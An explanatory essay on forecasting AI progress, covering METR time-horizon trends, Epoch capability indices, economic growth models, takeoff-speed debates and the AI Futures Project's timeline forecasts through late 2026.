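In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor bet that none would. He argued that people learn much of what they know through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine that had only read about such things would eventually reveal that it was not human.

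Their rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and place at least as high as two of the three people in the judges' rankings.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations with it and a person at once. The researchers had told the model to play a particular character. This does not settle the bet, which gives judges two hours, long enough to return to earlier answers and look for inconsistencies. The bet runs for another three years, and Kurzweil's position is much stronger than it was in 2010. It may now be harder to make a program hide what it knows than to make it answer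 the questions, because a contestant that can prove new theorems is obviously not an ordinary person. Winning the bet would not confirm all of his 2029 prediction, which includes basically everything people can do.

### Demand and economic growth

Capable machines transform an economy only if people want much more of what the machines produce. In October 2026 Quiggin returned to his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book after he read a discussion of how AI would affect growth and realised that he had already sketched the relevant analysis. That analysis depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the computing people buy when its price falls by one per cent.

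If *p* is the price and *ε* the elasticity, the quantity people buy is *A*·*p*^(−*ε*), and their total spending is

*A* · *p*^(1 − *ε*).

Suppose the price of computing halves ten times, which takes twenty years at the pace of Moore's law. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, spending on computing falls to a quarter. If it is 1, spending stays the same, and if it is 1.2, spending quadruples.

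*Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) describes two very different futures. If the elasticity is below 1, computers go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy grows as slowly as before. If it is above 1, computing takes over more and more activities, which then improve as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example is communications, where he puts technical progress at 4% or 5% a year until about 1990 and at 70% afterwards. A few years of 70% progress across the whole economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even without a singularity. Growth continues at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition he calls a knife-edge.

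In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay near 1 because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last.

The economist J. W. Mason replied to *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) that the usual measurements would give an elasticity near 1 whatever its true value. Statisticians treat a computer that is twice as fast as two computers. If people keep buying the same number of machines at the same price while speed doubles, statisticians record twice as much computing at half the price, which implies an elasticity of 1. Between 2001 and 2011, the official quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133%, but their total value rose by only 3%. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 1.04, although nearly all the extra quantity came from the adjustment for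 quality. Mason concluded that computers were becoming almost free without transforming the economy.

Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies the argument to AI. The price of the text that models process and produce is falling quickly, and demand is rising just as noticeably. He asks whether demand will rise fast enough for the companies that run the largest data centres to earn the revenue they expect. If superintelligent agents arrive, he thinks AI could grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely unaffected. In that case most of the investment would be lost and the data centre boom would end abruptly. In late November he found this outcome a bit more plausible, but he added that nobody could be sure.

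He gives no date for either outcome, but he identifies an assumption behind Kurzweil's curve. Chips keep getting cheaper partly because customers pay for the next generation of factories and research. If the elasticity falls below 1, each fall in price reduces the industry's revenue, leaving less money to sustain the trend.

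## Measuring and extrapolating AI capability

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in computer price-performance and then guessed what abilities the improvement would bring. Researchers now measure what AI systems can do, so forecasters can extrapolate those abilities directly. The most widely quoted series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

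### From human hours to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

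Each AI model tried every task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

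OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. A factor of five implies that *β* is ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. The formula then gives o3 an 80% chance on a 22-minute task, a 12% chance on an 18-hour task, and a 99% chance on a task that takes a person about half a minute. The 99% figure is calculated from the formula; METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

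A model's success rate can vary widely between individual tasks, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours by the original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

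Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by two doublings, so models would do 80% of the time what they did 50% of the time 14 months earlier.

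### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR published a new version with 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another update with longer tasks, and METR's estimated doubling time was then 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

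Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours today. The three rates give very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Months until 167 hours (a month of work) | Months until 2,000 hours (a year of work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12-fold | 184 hours | 23 | 47 |
| 131 days | 48-fold | 760 hours | 15 | 30 |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 1,600 hours | 12 | 25 |

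After two years, the highest forecast is nearly nine times the lowest. The original paper's confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implies growth of between 8-fold and 21-fold in two years, far below what either newer rate implies. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling their tasks and the models' attempts, so it shows how much the estimate might change with other tasks but leaves out the chance that the trend itself would change.

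"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" warned that the trend could change and noted that o3 was already well above the trend line, which might mean that progress had sped up in 2024. Its simple extrapolation reached a horizon of one month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model with a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would have successors with one-month horizons by spring 2027.

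The older trend led Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, to underestimate AI progress. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours. Within weeks METR measured Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

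The three doubling times cover different periods, so they do not by themselves show steady acceleration. When METR combined its January measurements with its old ones for models before 2023, the doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, the same as the old tasks gave for that period. The estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, so November's 110 days would be a slowdown. The tasks had changed by then, which makes the comparison loose, but it shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the trend's start date.

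### Wide error bars and tidy tasks

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace.

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Its January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for five of them. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A recent acceleration would show up mainly in the newest models, whose horizons were measured least reliably. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell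 whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real.

Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope than in any single model's measured horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This defence is sensible for the middle of the range but less convincing at the top, where a few long tasks determine the newest models' horizons and hardly affect those of older models.

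Some critics think the whole measure is too generous. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard when the main weakness of these systems is their reliability. He adds that Mythos still had plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people who timed them small and biased. Computers score the work automatically, no task involves dealing with anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR agrees with much of this. It has found that AI performance drops substantially when people, instead of automatic tests, judge the work as a whole.

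Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. This is fairly good evidence that tidy tasks don't distort the growth rate, although a computer can mark even the messy tasks in this set.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's November tasks included asking models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' ability is very uneven. Measuring how fast models are improving at such work would require results from more than one date, and nobody yet has a long series.

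### Jumps, slopes and the choice of tasks

In late 2024, AI companies began releasing "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first. Companies trained these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forecasters need to know whether these models caused a one-time jump in capability or changed the slope of the trend.

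Epoch AI tested this with several measures, including its own Epoch Capabilities Index. An ordinary benchmark is useful for only a few years, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore joined many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model an ability *θ* and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and assumed that

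expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they share no tests. METR's formula has the same form but uses the logarithm of the time humans take instead of the estimated difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses hindcasts to compare eight curves on four measures. On three of them (Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep, which suggests that these models brought both a jump in capability and faster improvement.

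The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as a sharp break did. Epoch AI points out that companies changed several things within the same few months, including how much computing models use while answering, so any or all of these changes could be the cause.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models and could have missed a break. A straight line can still reflect fast progress. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into the time humans would need for the tasks and finds a doubling every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4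 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, so the length of the horizon depends on the tasks at least as much as on the model.

METR's January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can change a trend. The new tasks lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. A line through just those two models now gives a doubling time of 151 days instead of 172. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Changes of that size are too small to explain a doubling or tripling of the slope, but all three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the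 answers.

A deeper objection is that "acceleration" may have no fixed meaning here. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. Any stretching of the scale that keeps the order would then be just as valid, even one that turns a straight line into a curve. The index partly avoids this problem, since equal steps in *θ* always multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. Hours of human work are easier to interpret. But nobody knows whether going from 100 hours to 200 is as hard for an AI as going from one to two, so a constant doubling time could still hide a change in the difficulty of progress.

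### Two years of progress in one

Capability scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at the company and used its own version of Epoch's index, which included scores for unreleased models. Taking everything into account, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

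One year at 1.9 times the old pace brings 1.9 years of progress, as would a jump worth 0.9 years followed by a year at the old pace. Total progress would be the same at the end of the first year and then diverge. A threshold ten years away at the old pace would take 9.1 years to reach with the jump and 5.3 years if the faster pace continued.

The evidence for a slope change comes from the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. After that step, capability keeps climbing across the internal models. But there are only three, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,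 Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. They are good evidence that the steeper trend lasted most of a year, but much weaker evidence about the next few years.

If METR is right that most of the current speed-up comes from AI's help with research, the faster pace should last, since the help doesn't go away. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued. Naam, however, notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the change to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

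Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's own doubts: the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that METR was right.

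Readers cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also worry about METR's independence, since it needs Anthropic's permission to look. Anthropic can see all the data, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who agreed with many of the conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

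The result is also hard to reconcile with the public trend. If scores on the index rise by a fixed amount with each doubling of the time horizon, progress at 1.9 times the old pace should cut a 131-day doubling time to 69 days. METR's November figure for public models is about 110 days. The unreleased models may account for part of the difference, and a line fitted to several years of releases would be slow to show a recent change in pace.

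### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam, a technology writer, compared these trends with how well AI companies' models do the companies' own work. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index, using its past relation to METR's measurements, were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

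Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff know its code. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's real programming work to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between about 2-fold and 7-fold, which messier tasks could easily explain.

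A constant gap would not be a serious problem for forecasters, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the trend on METR's tasks is too steep for real research, and dates based on it will be increasingly wrong.

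OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons, if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints):

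| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon at OpenAI grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Models got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones. This would fit both Naam's finding and METR's, but contradict the earlier result that the two horizons grow at the same pace.

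The 80% row is fragile, however, because it extends a curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those the curve is based on. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, with a doubling time of less than eight months.

Records of real work can also mislead because people choose what to delegate. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks of the same length, so success rates understate the progress. Researchers may also withhold tasks they expect an agent to fail, which inflates its success rate. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI's figures also rely on estimates of how long the work would take a person. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

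Naam is right that nobody should read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's work. His argument that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest is weaker, because it covers only a few months and relies on the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon matters more to someone who can quickly check an agent's work and try again, while even an 80% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks.

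### Why METR fits an exponential

METR has considered S-curves and rejects them for now, because it has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. It adds that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, the same difficulty that Modis faced with computing. Epoch AI's eight candidate curves all either grow steadily or accelerate, and none is an S-curve.

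This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but a slowdown could easily go undetected in METR's data. Even at half its ceiling, a series is only one doubling below its original exponential, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain for METR to detect so small a shortfall from it alone. METR would have needed several more models, and reliable long tasks to test them on.

A more useful argument for a slowdown is based on company spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning took up a tiny share of the computing budget, companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so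 the author expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's estimate for November 2026 is the same, so the forecast slowdown had not appeared in the trend by then. It could still appear in the forecast's remaining year.

METR argued against curves steeper than an exponential because a hyperbolic curve fitted much worse, but it used models released only up to March 2025. In Epoch AI's tests a year later, two exponentials with different slopes predicted METR's horizons since 2023 better than a single exponential did, and some steeper curves also did well. The data therefore no longer justify extending a single exponential from 2019, but they leave open which of the faster curves should replace it.

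## Forecasting with discontinuities included

Forecasters who cannot tell which curve will hold can keep the trend as their central case and assign explicit probabilities to departures from it. The simplest way is to estimate a single probability of a break. More ambitious models extrapolate from past breaks or simulate the causes that might change the trend.

### A yearly chance of a break

Suppose each year brings a 3% chance of an upward break in the trend and a 3% chance of a downward one. The probability of no break is then 94% in any given year and 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, over ten years.

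To get dates from this, a forecaster also has to decide what a break does. Let an upward break double the pace of progress and a downward break halve it, and count only the first break. If a threshold is *N* years away at the current pace and the break comes after *b* years, the series reaches the threshold in year

*b* + (*N* − *b*)/2 after an upward break, or *b* + 2(*N* − *b*) after a downward one.

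With a threshold ten years away, a break after four years changes the arrival date to year 7 or year 16. Weighting every possible break by its probability gives a spread of dates:

| Years to the threshold at the current pace | No break before then | Early | Late | Range with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 23% | 23% | year 7 to year 16 |
| 20 | 29% | 35% | 35% | year 12 to year 36 |
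| 40 | 8% | 46% | 46% | year 22 to year 76 |

The median date in each row is the same as in plain extrapolation because upward and downward breaks are equally likely. If downward breaks stop growth instead of halving it, the series never reaches the threshold in 23% of cases for the ten-year forecast and 46% for the forty-year forecast.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of discontinuities. With a 1% annual chance of one in each direction, the trend has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 35% if the annual chance is 5%. Historical counts of large jumps suggest a rate well below 1% a year, but they leave out slowdowns and gradual changes in slope, which affect forecast dates more.

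Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considered this approach for METR's time horizons. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he asked whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes. The group's rule of thumb is Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted *n* years survives another *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). METR's trend was about seven years old at the end of 2025, so it would have a 41% chance of lasting another ten years and a 19% chance of lasting another thirty. An eighty-year-old trend in price-performance would have an 89% chance of lasting another ten. The formula gives almost the same answers as Laplace's rule and, like it, uses only the trend's age.

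### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's link between hardware and AI, extrapolated the breaks themselves. In "Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of exponential curves. He called each one a growth mode:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
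|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

If another transition brings a similar speed-up, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson also observed that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode. He concluded that a new mode might appear within the next century, although he called the evidence weak. In later work he argued that the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human workers, especially computer emulations of human brains.

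This forecast does not assume that growth will stay smooth, so the usual objection to extrapolation does not apply to it. But it is based on only two transitions between three growth modes. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, growth would be slower than in the industrial mode. Even the 80% interval runs from three days to seven weeks.

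The figure for industry is also doubtful. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, but the world economy has recently grown by about 3%, which doubles output in about 23 years. If the doubling time is 23 years, growth sped up only 40-fold from farming to industry, and the next doubling time would be between one and seven months. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the forecast depends heavily on one fitted number. The older figures are no more reliable, because estimates of prehistoric output are mostly estimates of population.

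### Roodman's random hyperbola

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster had found in population. His "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020) used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out a minor term, the core of the model is

d*Y*/d*t* = *s*·*Y*^(1+*B*) + random shocks,

where *Y* is world output and *s* sets the overall pace. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. A shock has lasting effects, because a lucky century makes the economy larger and a larger economy grows faster. By running the equation many times, Roodman obtained a range of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047.

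He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it showed that the world economy is less stable than decades of steady growth suggest. He also found that a version of the model that included damage to natural resources could end in collapse.

The date depends on the size of the economy, not on its current growth rate. Without shocks, a hyperbolic curve with growth rate *g* reaches infinity after 1/(*B*·*g*) years. To reach it by 2047, world output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate of 3%. Starting from the actual rate would move the date to about 2080.

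The shocks are also frequent, small and independent, so they never permanently change *B*. Such a change made von Foerster's formula fail, and Roodman's range of dates does not account for one.

### Whether AI will jump

Researchers also disagree about whether AI in particular will advance in a jump. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for expecting gradual progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He counts progress as gradual if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate, so even this gradual scenario would transform the economy very quickly.

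He reasoned that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version. Because many companies compete to profit from such systems, that version will already have had large effects by the time the better one arrives. A jump would require all of these companies to have overlooked a valuable improvement.

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a reason to expect abrupt change. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere near doing so. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution was not selecting for the skills that set people apart, such as science, so its slow progress towards them does not show that they are hard to reach gradually. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,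 is AI that can do almost everything people can.) People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets a whole population share what each person learns.

Yudkowsky's other main argument compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite one layer at a time. Each layer slightly raised *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. When *k* reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. If each improvement in AI leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, a small change in the input could start explosive growth.

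AI Impacts answers that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else. Even then, it adds, the result would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The group said it would find the argument stronger with quantitative evidence about the loop. METR's estimate that AI has caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is such evidence. Zvi quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck likely to prevent more progress over the next twelve months, though METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. So far, the loop appears to be speeding up progress gradually rather than causing a jump.

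The remaining arguments for a jump are weaker. A company could copy one human-level AI onto many computers overnight, but AI Impacts points out that the copies would replace only slightly worse programs already running on those machines. Another argument is that a machine able to do everything a person can will be far better than people at some tasks. Similarly, though, people can hand those tasks to machines earlier and keep doing the rest. If intelligence depends on one simple idea, finding it could produce a jump, but other simple inventions have seldom done so. Even a technology that is fairly likely to have a break somewhere in its history is much less likely to have one at a particular point, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

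Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question on which their predictions differed, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one, which is modest evidence. It also hardly counts as a jump, because a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier.

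### Continuity as a planning assumption

Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on the assumption that AI progress is approximately continuous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time, because they consider it plausible that AI will automate research and development and so speed up its own progress.

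Suppose a company tests its safety methods after each tenfold increase in research inputs. If inputs grow tenfold a year, the company has a year to fix any problems it finds. If AI makes inputs grow ten times as fast, it has about five weeks, even though capability still increases just as continuously with inputs. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI may have to take on more of the safety work. That would save time, but the work would then depend on systems whose own reliability needs checking.

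The assumption also allows for threshold effects, in which a smooth improvement suddenly makes a particular task possible. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A steady improvement in reliability per step therefore looks like a new ability to an observer who tracks only finished tasks.

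Shah and colleagues assume continuity only for general capability, so a sudden gain in one dangerous skill would not contradict that assumption. For misuse, they plan to define capability thresholds at which a model could help someone cause severe harm, match each threshold to a test score, and prepare safeguards based on forecasts of when models will reach that score. Tracking the reliability of the individual steps in an attack would give more warning than tracking completed attacks, because the trend in completed attacks could stay near zero until shortly before it becomes alarming.

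If progress is continuous, developers can learn from weaker systems. They can test a method, find out where it fails, and plan for the next few increases in scale instead of for an arbitrarily powerful machine. If they assume continuity and are wrong, tests on older systems will be poor evidence about a new one, and the first serious failure may come without a smaller one beforehand to learn from.

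Planning for a jump protects against that danger, but it requires safeguards that work the first time, so theoretical guarantees become more attractive than trial and error. It also gives more reason to prepare for a single decisive release, or for one company or country gaining an overwhelming lead. The drawback is that researchers have to work on systems they cannot yet examine. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they doubt that methods with strong guarantees will be ready in time. Given that deadline, it is reasonable for them to prefer methods that developers can apply to existing systems, but this preference does not make a jump less likely.

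### A trend with feedback

The AI Futures Project's model allows the trend to speed up or slow down for stated reasons. It starts with METR's time horizons and a guess about the horizon an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters then adjust the trend downward for possible limits on chips, investment, energy and staff, and upward for AI's help with AI research. They also usually assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, because an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would in effect have an infinite horizon.

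Once AI has taken over coding, progress depends increasingly on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model represents this with an equation like the one economists use for ideas that get harder to find:

d*S*/d*t* = *R*·*S*^(1−*β*).

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If we assume, as a simplification, that better software increases research effort in proportion to *S*^*α*, then growth is proportional to *S*^(1+*α*−*β*). Progress speeds up if *α* is larger than *β* and slows down if *α* is smaller.

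Small differences in this balance have large effects. In the model behind AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first. With typical settings in the December 2025 model, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so ten take 26 times as long as the first. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model. The simulations also include growing supplies of computing. Superintelligence follows within months of fully automated research in some simulations, while in others progress fades until companies build more computing capacity.

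This is a better way to include slope changes than sampling them at a fixed rate, because people can dispute each cause separately. It cannot include causes that the forecasters have not thought of. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, allowed for these by hand, setting his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's. Many of the inputs are also intuitive guesses, as the authors acknowledge.

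### How the dates moved

The December 2025 model predicted coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. With typical settings, the date for a similar milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the effect of early research automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Revising parameter estimates, expecting slower growth in computing and staff, and accounting for the computing that experiments need each added about a year. New evidence about AI mattered less than these corrections.

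The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives the medians for the Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's new measurements and faster progress in coding than the three had expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

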